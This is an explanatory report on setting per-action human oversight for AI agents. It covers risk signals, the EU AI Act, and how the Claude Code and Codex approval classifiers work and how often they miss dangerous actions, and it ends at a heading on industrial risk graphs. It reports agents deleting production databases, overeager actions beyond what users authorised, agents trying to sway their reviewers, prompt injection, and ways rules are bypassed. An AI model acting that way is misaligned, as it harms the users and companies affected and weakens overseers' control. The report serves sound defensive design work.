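# Deciding how much human oversight an AI action needs from combined risk signals

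## What it means to grade human oversight by action

An AI agent is a computer system that works toward a goal by taking steps in other systems, with little or no human involvement between steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. An agent can also use outside tools to query a database, send an email, issue a payment or run a command on a server. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard this ability as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

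Developers give a model descriptions of the tools it can use. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as an order to refund a certain amount to a certain customer. A separate program executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a "tool invocation" as any request by a model that makes an outside system read, write, send or otherwise act on information. In this sense, an action is one step by which an agent reads or changes something outside itself, such as reading a log file or deleting a database.

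A separate program executes the actions a model proposes, so each action can be checked before it runs. The check can let the action run, delay it, or hold it until a person approves it. Grading oversight by action means making this choice separately for each proposed action, based on how risky it is.

### Why one policy for all actions fails

The two simplest policies ignore risk. One is to have a person approve every action. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and an agent that waits for permission before each one saves its user little work. People also stop paying close attention to what they approve, so the approvals lose their value. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Anthropic's programming agent.

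The other policy is to let the agent run without approving any of its actions. The startup PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a programming agent deleted its production database, the live one those businesses depend on. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call deleted the database and its backups at the cloud provider, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. If that is right, a manager who had reviewed the agent's tasks that morning would have found nothing to worry about, because the danger was in one command. In October, Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV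 Show* (2026) described an agent that had reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition show.

Two anecdotes don't show how often agents make such mistakes. But even a rare mistake is serious when it does this much damage and nobody has to approve the action first, while the same error rate in reading log files would hardly matter. This is why some actions should get more human attention than others.

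### The four oversight levels

At level 0, the action runs immediately, before anyone can stop it, and the system records it. Someone may later read the record and repair any damage, or notice a pattern and change the agent's permissions.

Level 1 is notification with time to cancel. The system announces the action, waits for a fixed period, and goes ahead unless someone objects. This protects only if a person is watching and the period is long enough for them to understand what the agent is about to do. The announcement also has to come before the action. An email sent at the same time as its notice is at level 0, because the notice only serves as a faster log. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes an exchange as notification rather than control if the agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action.

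At level 2, one person has to approve the action, which now does not go ahead if nobody responds. The quality of the approval depends on what that person sees. A user who approved the plan "remove unused tables" could not have noticed that one command would name the wrong table. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the reviewer to see the specific operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the authority the user delegated.

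Level 3 requires two people to approve an action. The second approval is most useful when the two check the action separately. If the second person approves because the first already has, the extra delay brings very little benefit.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a different scale, which rates an agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, so a higher number means less oversight. An agent rated 1 needs explicit approval for every action, and an agent rated 2 may act after a timeout unless a human intervenes. At 3, a human reads aggregated logs daily. At 4, exceptions go to a person while routine actions pass unreviewed. At 5, no one reviews individual actions. The scale has no level for two-person approval. The larger difference is that it gives each agent a single rating instead of rating each action. This works poorly at 4, where the oversight an action gets depends on whether it counts as an exception.

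### Grading an action and classifying a system

The law also tends to classify whole systems. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk" because of their use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas concerned. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. Its current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

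One provision of the article applies to individual decisions. Nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition at a distance, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes oversight level 3 a legal requirement, except in police, migration, border and asylum uses where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

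Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. High-risk systems already on the market by the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

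The Act classifies AI systems by their use, so a firm cannot tell from a system's legal class how much oversight a particular action needs. "Agent" is not a legal category in the Act, but Nannini and colleagues work out what the law requires of common types. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, and that classification covers the whole system, even when it is only adding interviews to a calendar. A customer service agent that pays refunds is generally subject only to the Act's transparency duties, unless it takes part in credit or insurance decisions. The same is true of a programming agent with access to a company's cloud infrastructure, although other EU laws may apply to it. The oversight rules in Article 14 would therefore apply when the hiring agent adds a calendar entry, but not when the programming agent deletes a database. Those rules exist to protect health, safety and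 fundamental rights, and lost data often harms only the company that lost it, so this is not a fault in the Act.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, calibrated to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It also allows approval requirements to relax as an agent proves reliable. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide how to weigh the three considerations, which can easily conflict. For example, an action may be risky but easy to reverse, or almost certainly harmless but permanent.

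Surapani and colleagues also decide oversight separately for each action. They draw on complete mediation, an old computer security principle that requires a check on every access at the moment of use, rather than granting broad permission at the start and trusting everything that follows. In their view, a consent screen at the start of a task cannot provide the oversight that Article 14 demands, because people must also be able to intervene while the system is running.

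They also identify a weakness in judging each action separately. An agent can make a series of permitted reads and combine the results into information nobody meant it to have, which a check on one call at a time will miss. They reviewed 89 primary sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what the original task requires. Grading by action therefore also needs some limit on cumulative use, and classifying the system remains useful for deciding what the agent may access.

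### From several ratings to one level

In an invented example, an operations agent at a company proposes to read a log, email a customer, refund $400, and delete a production database table that has a day-old backup. Each action has a rating from 1 to 4 on three risk signals, which are properties that bear on its risk: severity (how bad an error would be), irreversibility (how hard it would be to undo), and likelihood of error. The table of ratings also gives the loss that would remain after any recovery and the probability that the action is wrong.

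| Action | Severity | Irreversibility | Likelihood of error | Loss if wrong | Probability of error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read a log | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1 | 1% | $0.01 |
| B: email a customer | 2 | 4 | 2 | $50 | 2% | $1 |
| C: refund $400 | 3 | 2 | 3 | $400 | 3% | $12 |
| D: delete a production table | 4 | 3 | 1 | $200,000 | 1% | $2,000 |

The task is to find a function that takes the three ratings and returns one oversight level:

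f(severity, irreversibility, likelihood of error) = 0, 1, 2 or 3

Three ratings with four values each make 64 combinations, and each combination can have any of four oversight levels. That gives 4⁶⁴ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and most of them are absurd.

A practical system chooses the oversight level in stages. Someone or something rates each risk signal, a combination rule merges the ratings into a combined risk, and set boundaries determine the values at which the oversight level changes. Checks then compare the risk estimates and assigned levels with what actually happens. An error at any stage can lead to the wrong level of oversight, for example when a bad rule combines perfect ratings or when an agent's careless estimate of its own reliability is fed into a good rule.

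Adding up the ratings gives action A a score of 3 and actions B, C and D (the email, the refund and the deletion) a score of 8 each, so those three receive the same oversight wherever the boundaries lie. Multiplying the ratings is worse because the deletion, the most dangerous of the three, gets the lowest score, 12, compared with 16 for the email and 18 for the refund.

The trouble arises because the ratings form ordinal scales, whose categories have an order but no defined distances. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. In the example, the loss rises 50-fold from the action with severity 1 to the one with severity 2, 8-fold from there to severity 3, and 500-fold from severity 3 to severity 4. Since only the order has meaning, any other labels in the same order would work equally well. If the company had called its categories 1, 2, 3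 and 10, the sums would be 8 for the refund and 14 for the deletion. With the labels 1, 5, 6 and 7, they would be 17 and 14, which reverses the ranking even though nobody has changed their mind about either action.

The order of the ratings alone shows only that reading the log should never get more oversight than the other actions, because it has the lowest rating on every signal. Between any two of the remaining actions, each is worse than the other on at least one signal, so the ratings alone can't determine which needs more oversight. Someone has to decide how much severity outweighs a given amount of irreversibility, and adding the ratings together sets this trade-off without anyone noticing.

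Expected loss, the probability that an action is wrong times the loss if it is, avoids the problem because multiplying these two quantities is meaningful. The refund's expected loss is 0.03 × $400 = $12, and the deletion's is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000. The AI Act's definition of risk, which Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces beside the article, also combines the probability of harm with its severity, though it does not prescribe multiplication. Irreversibility needs no separate factor, because the loss is what remains after recovery. The customer email, for example, is rated 4 because nobody can unsend it, but a mistaken email costs about $50, and its expected loss is only $1.

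This clarity depends on someone supplying the figures. A person can often tell that an action is hard to undo without being able to put a dollar value on the consequences, and some harms, such as a breach of privacy, have no agreed dollar value. Rough figures may still be enough to rank actions. The deletion would have a lower expected loss than the refund only if its probability of error were below 0.006%, and the example puts it at 1%, more than 160 times as high. Expected loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how large a single loss could be. The deletion's expected loss is $2,000, but it would cost nothing 99 times in 100 and $200,000 the other time. A company that could not survive a $200,000 loss has reason to ask for more oversight than it would based on the average alone.

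## The risk signals and oversight levels that agent systems use today

The ratings for the invented operations agent were supplied in advance, but in a working system a person, a program or a model has to produce them, often after the agent requests an action and before the action runs. Current systems use seven signals: severity, irreversibility, reach, likelihood of error, the agent's stated confidence, whether the user authorised the action, and whether untrusted content prompted it. The best-documented systems are two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies have published how their approval checks work and how often they fail.

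### Severity, irreversibility and reach

A company can estimate part of an action's severity before any agent runs, based on the type of operation and what it acts on. For example, a mistaken payment is worse than a mistaken file search. The rest depends on the circumstances. Pushing (uploading) code changes to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private to the team, but may leak the code if the public can read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that looks up the repository's visibility before the push runs.

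Severity estimates fail when the system is wrong about the target. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had rated the severity of this action, it would have assumed it was deleting the user's own job.

A tool's developer can label it as destructive, which signals irreversibility before the agent starts work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool with this label, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. The check depends on the developer's honesty and care, since it misses a destructive tool that has no label.

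Other actions are irreversible only in some circumstances. For example, the command `git reset --hard` discards work only if the programmer has changes not yet committed to the project's history. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code first checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the model that reviews the action. If a deletion command refers to its target through a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation, the reviewer can't tell what would be deleted, so Claude Code blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path or the user names it.

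Reach is how many people or systems an action affects. Sometimes the command shows its reach, as when an `--all` flag would include other users' jobs on a shared computing cluster. But one short command that changes a company's DNS records, which direct traffic to its servers, can affect every customer. Claude Code blocks both actions by default.

These three signals overlap. When Anthropic graded the harm in real Claude Code sessions, it combined all three into one scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, a 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. If the signals were rated separately, deleting a shared database might score high on both severity and irreversibility because the data is gone, and adding the ratings would count that loss twice.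 A single scale avoids this, but a 5 could mean either a small permanent loss or a large one that someone can repair.

### Likelihood of error and stated confidence

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a step that estimates how likely a given action is to be wrong. Systems mostly rely on substitutes for that estimate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests considering request frequency, the time of day, the request's source and any recent anomalies. A program can compute these signals when the request arrives, without a language model. However, they identify unusual requests, and a mistaken request can look ordinary.

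Another substitute is the agent's track record. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) uses the share of recent checks that an agent's work has passed. This signal exists only after some of the agent's work has been checked, and it is weakest for rare actions. An agent that has edited thousands of files correctly may have no record of deleting production tables.

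The agent can also state its own confidence when it proposes an action, which takes almost no effort to collect. But an agent that has misread its task may be just as confident in the misreading, and a confidence of 90% is informative only if the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports that figure. Anthropic removes everything the agent has written in its own voice before the reviewing model judges an action, because the agent could otherwise write that a target is "definitely agent-owned" and persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, leaving in the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions, meaning well-intentioned steps beyond what the user had authorised.

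By contrast, the model that reviews Codex's actions receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives the reviewer more context, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to influence the reviewer.

### User authorisation and untrusted content

A reviewing model usually infers authorisation from the conversation, so the signal exists only at the time of the request and can change with the user's next message. Authorisation affects the likelihood of error more than the size of the loss. If the user has explicitly asked to delete a particular database, the deletion is much less likely to be a mistake, but it is just as permanent.

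Claude Code interprets authorisation narrowly. If a user writes "you can force-push" without naming the branch, that does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. An approval normally covers one action. Even so, the reviewer most often errs in judging consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but had treated something like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

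A user's restriction can also be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, because it looks for restrictions such as "don't push" in the conversation each time it reviews an action. A similar problem arises when one agent hands part of its task to another. The first agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so everything the second agent does looks as if the user authorised it. Claude Code therefore also reviews the handoff.

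Untrusted content is a risk because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or tool result to redirect the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way to bypass authorisation, since the agent follows the planted instructions with the user's authority. They want the authorisation check to use two separate records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the content behind the request came from. Claude Code's scanner looks for suspicious instructions in each tool result before the agent reads it, but such a scanner will miss some.

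The two signals overlap, because an injected action is usually also one the user never asked for. Claude Code relies on this overlap. Its reviewing model doesn't receive tool results, but it can still block an upload of passwords to an unknown website, whatever prompted the upload. But without those results, the reviewer can't trace where details came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

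AWS objects to letting a language model make the final decision. A model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent can be manipulated into rating a dangerous request as low-risk, so AWS wants fixed rules to decide, with the model's rating as an optional input that the rules check again. But fixed rules often match text, and Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push` won't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Such rules also can't tell whether a user's vague request covers a particular deletion. Claude Code and Codex both use fixed rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest.

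### How Claude Code assigns a level

Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode it asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In other modes it edits files in the working folder without asking, plans without editing, refuses anything that would need a prompt, or skips nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

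Users and companies can add their own rules to deny an action, ask about it or allow it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A rule denying every command for Amazon's cloud therefore also blocks a listing command that a narrower rule allows. Because ask rules come before allow rules, a user can allow all `git` commands and still require a prompt for pushes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" in which a person reviews only actions that neither a deny rule nor an allow rule has settled. In that design, an allow rule for all `git` commands would let every push through.

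In auto mode, if no rule decides whether an action can run, Claude Code runs read-only actions and edits in the working folder without further review, except for a few protected files and some reads outside the folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about that action step by step.

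In Claude Code's auto mode, an action the classifier approves runs at level 0 of the four-level scale, because no person sees it first. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach, usually without a person reviewing the action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which is level 2. Auto mode therefore uses levels 0 and 2, plus outright refusal, and has no equivalent of levels 1 and 3.

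No numerical score combines the signals. A user's explicit request can lift many blocks, so authorisation compensates for severity. The classifier should still never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even on request. Anthropic cites test results and incidents to justify parts of this design, but gives no reason for the thresholds of three and 20, which users can't change.

### How Codex assigns a level

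Codex starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent can edit files in its working folder but can't reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run at level 0, and those that would cross its boundary need approval. This first test depends on where an action takes place, so it can allow a harmful edit inside the folder and hold a harmless download for approval.

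OpenAI lets users choose whether Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. By default the user answers these requests, which makes them level 2. Users can instead choose Auto-review, in which a separate model rates each request for risk and for the user's authorisation. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the risk ratings as low, medium, high or critical, and the authorisation ratings as unknown, low, medium or high.

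Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough user authorisation and no matching deny rule. The policy denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Authorisation can therefore compensate for high risk but not critical risk, a clearer limit than most systems state.

OpenAI doesn't explain its choice of boundaries. The documentation requires "enough" authorisation but doesn't specify which of the four categories is enough. In an early version, introduced in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, the reviewer approved a request only if its risk score was below 80. The description of the change gives no reason for choosing 80. Switching to named categories removed this arbitrary number, but the model still determines the boundary between high and critical risk.

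After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt its work. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer model checks the retry and may deny it again. The user's approval is evidence for the model's decision, whereas at level 2 the person's approval is final.

### Published error rates

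The two companies tested their reviewers on different sets of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Codex. The rates for Claude Code come from Anthropic's engineering account and its August announcement.

| Reviewer | Actions tested | Dangerous actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
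| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | n/a | 0.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | n/a |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | n/a |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | n/a |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Real requests that users had approved | n/a | 0.9% |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | n/a |
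| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | n/a |

The 17% and 9.7% figures don't show that Codex performs better, because one test used real actions and the other synthetic ones. The 17% also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Miss rates also depend heavily on which cases a test includes. Codex's miss rate on prompt injections rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let those through because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed.

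Anthropic has published error rates that show a trade-off between unnecessary blocks and missed actions. With the first stage alone, the classifier would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding the second stage cuts unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful the missed actions are, which Anthropic doesn't quantify.

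Few Codex actions reached a person in an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

The classifiers replace human reviewers, who may do worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Still, it would take a big difference in motivation to close a gap this large.

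Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity or worse that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with much worse results. The test used 128 scenarios built from four server administration tasks, varying how specific the prompt was, how far damage could spread and how risky the task was. Claude Code produced 253 actions. Of the 142 that should have been blocked, auto mode let 115 through, or 81%. Another model labelled the actions, with some human checks, and raters can disagree about what a vague request permits.

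Only 160 actions in that test reached the classifier. The published rates imply that it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked, and that another 51 dangerous actions ran without reaching it. A better classifier would not have stopped those 51, because the fixed rules that decide which actions need review never sent them to it.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% on average succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode's classifier had little left to prevent. For Codex, the rate without restrictions was 19.03%, so its safeguards blocked about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI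 had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

### AWS's guidance and an Internet-Draft

AWS's guidance is for companies that build their own agents, and two of its pages give different rules. Under the security guidance already mentioned, read-only operations run on their own and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and external communications need stricter approval, which could mean one reviewer, several, or approval through a separate channel. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases oversight on impact and reversibility instead. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run with notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval.

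A low-risk, easily reversed write, such as correcting a typo in a customer record, therefore needs a reviewer under the first scheme but not under the second. The "notify" tier is also weaker than level 1 because AWS describes no waiting period in which the operator could cancel the action.

Because of the "or" in the second scheme, an irreversible action needs approval even if its severity is low. The operations agent's customer email therefore needs approval, although its expected loss is only $1. The $400 refund has an expected loss of $12 but is fairly easy to undo, so a company that considers it medium-risk would only notify someone. This rule protects against permanent harm, but it also makes reviewers spend time on trivial actions that can't be undone.

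AWS justifies tiers by citing the reviewer fatigue that Anthropic also describes, but it gives no data to support the boundaries between them and leaves the details to each company's policy. It gives more definite practical advice, saying that the safe default is usually to block an action if no reviewer responds in time. It also says that a reviewer who approves a type of action in advance should limit that approval to a specific command or resource, and that riskier operations should need fresh confirmation or be ineligible for advance approval.

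Zagarella's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and has no official standing. The version of 24 August 2026 describes a check that uses a risk signal to set a required level of assurance and lets an action proceed only if it meets that level. For agent actions, the levels range from autonomous execution, to preparing a draft for a person to confirm, to stopping until someone authorises the action. The proposal deliberately leaves out how to compute the risk, how many levels to have and how to map risk to levels. It does specify what to record, including the risk value, the method that produced it, the required level, whether the action met that level and whether the check happened before the action. An auditor could use these records to compare systems that rate risk in different ways.

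The draft also suggests an optional rule for changing levels over time. One failed check immediately raises the requirement for that class of action by one level, while lowering it again takes a sustained run of good results. Zagarella argues that missing a dangerous action usually does far more harm than temporary extra oversight. This is reasonable, but the draft gives two conditions for raising the level that don't always agree. In one section, a single failure is enough, while in the next, the level rises only when the share of passed checks falls below a lower threshold. If an agent passes 19 of its last 20 checks and the threshold is 90%, the first condition raises the level and the second doesn't.

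### Tiered Agentic Oversight in healthcare

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reviews medical cases rather than an agent's actions, but it is the clearest example of how risk and confidence can diverge. One model chooses the expertise a case needs, such as a nurse's or a cardiologist's, and another assigns agents with that expertise to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation.

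A case can move up a tier if any agent recommends it or the tier's agents jointly decide on it. The higher tier can refuse the case and send it back with feedback. A final model then combines all the opinions into one assessment. The higher tiers also consist of AI agents, and asking a human clinician is a separate step.

When every method used the same underlying model, the system scored highest on all five safety benchmarks, although some of the leads were small. On medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), it scored 62.0, and the next best method scored 57.1. On another benchmark the scores were 92.0 and 91.3, which is well within the reported variation. When Kim and colleagues let each rival method use the model that suited it best, their system led on four of the five benchmarks. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, which suggests that the first review matters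 more than later escalations. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

Kim and colleagues found that requests for human review often came with higher agent confidence. When agents triggered a review with confidence above 0.90, the system had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. The score measures how confident an agent is in its assessment of the risk, so an agent that is 95% sure a case is dangerous has a strong reason to request a doctor's review.

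The same number would mean something different if it measured confidence that a proposed treatment was correct, so a system that combines signals has to specify what the confidence is about. Kim and colleagues set no numerical threshold for either signal and let each agent judge when to recommend escalation, so the finding describes how their agents behaved and isn't a formula for others to copy. It is still evidence against sending a case to a person only when confidence is low, since that rule would have kept many of the most dangerous cases away from clinicians.

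## How risk graphs in IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 set a required level of protection

None of the agent systems described so far derives its boundaries from a stated amount of acceptable harm. Engineers who protect people from chemical plants and factory machines do this with a risk graph, a decision tree that leads from a few ratings of a hazard to a required level of protection. Baybutt's *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* traces the method to a German standard from 1994. The best-known versions are in two international standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in any industry. ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe.

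The graphs apply to automatic safeguards, such as a trip that shuts a valve when pressure in a vessel gets too high. A team rates the hazard as it would be without the safeguard, and the graph gives the reliability the safeguard needs.

### Safety integrity levels and performance levels

If a vessel would burst once in 10 years without its trip (automatic shutdown), and its owner tolerates one burst in 5,000 years, the trip must make bursts 500 times less frequent. It can therefore fail at most once in every 500 emergencies. The 500 is the risk reduction factor, which *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* (Torres-Echeverria, 2014) defines as the actual risk divided by the tolerable risk. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a range of risk reduction factors.

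| SIL | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The trip in the example therefore needs SIL 2.

This table is for safeguards that act only occasionally, like a car's airbag. For those in constant use, like its brakes, the standard defines the same four levels by failures per hour. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) shows how confusing this can be, using the example of a safeguard that fails once in 50 years on average and protects against two hazards. It reaches only SIL 1 for a hazard that arises every two weeks, because any failure soon causes an accident. It reaches SIL 3 for a hazard that arises once in ten years, because the frequent hazard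 reveals a failure within about two weeks, usually long before the rare one arises. A SIL therefore describes how well a safeguard handles a particular hazard, and the same equipment can have different SILs for different hazards.

ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), which also limit dangerous failures per hour. Level a allows between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, level b between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, level c between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, and level d between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Level e requires fewer than 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million hours. Levels b and c each span about a factor of three, and together they cover the same range as SIL 1. The level that a particular safeguard needs is called its required performance level, or PLr.

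### The IEC 61508 graph

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of IEC 61508's first edition, treats risk as frequency times consequence and splits frequency into three factors, leaving four parameters to rate. The categories in the table below come from an example in IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, as Torres-Echeverria summarises it.

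| Parameter | What it measures | Example categories |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence (C) | Expected deaths if people are present | CA: minor injury; CB: 0.01 to 0.1; CC: 0.1 to 1; CD: more than 1 |
| Exposure (F) | Share of the time that people are in the danger zone | FA: under 10%; FB: 10% or more |
| Avoidance (P) | Whether people could still avoid the harm | PA: yes, under set conditions; PB: otherwise |
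| Demand rate (W) | How often the event would occur without the safeguard | W1: under 0.1D a year; W2: 0.1D to D; W3: D to 10D |

Each company chooses the number D so that the risk left after applying the graph is tolerable. The team rates the consequence by multiplying the number of people present by their vulnerability, which is 0.01 for a small release of toxic or flammable material, 0.1 for a large one and 1 for an explosion. A large release near three people counts as 0.3 deaths, which is rated CC.

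The team can choose PA only if something alerts the operator that the safeguard has failed, there is a separate way to shut the plant down or escape, and the operator has more than an hour to act or is certain to have enough time.

The first three ratings lead to one of six rows, and the demand rate selects a column. ABB (2003) prints the outputs in this arrangement:

| Row | Paths that lead to it | W3 | W2 | W1 |
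|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | CA | a | – | – |
| X2 | CB-FA-PA | 1 | a | – |
| X3 | CB-FA-PB, CB-FB-PA, CC-FA-PA | 2 | 1 | a |
| X4 | CB-FB-PB, CC-FA-PB, CC-FB-PA, CD-FA-PA | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| X5 | CC-FB-PB, CD-FA-PB, CD-FB-PA | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X6 | CD-FB-PB | b | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are SILs. A dash means no safety requirement, and "a" means no special safety requirement. Since "a" is one step below SIL 1, it corresponds to a required risk reduction factor of ten or less. A "b" means a single safety function is not enough, so the company has to add other protection or make the plant itself less dangerous.

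If the three people near the large release are there most of the day and could not escape, the path is CC-FB-PB, which leads to row X5. With a medium demand rate, the safeguard needs SIL 3. If they were there less than 10% of the time, the path would end in row X4 and the safeguard would need only SIL 2.

From CB onwards, each worse rating moves the result down one row, and each higher demand rate moves it one column to the left, so the graph in effect adds up ratings. Adding ratings gave misleading scores for the invented operations agent because the steps between its categories had no defined size. Addition works here only if each step multiplies the risk by about the same amount, so engineers have to choose categories for which this is roughly true. If every step multiplies the risk by ten, for example, adding ratings multiplies risk just as adding exponents multiplies powers of ten.

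### The ISO 13849-1 graph

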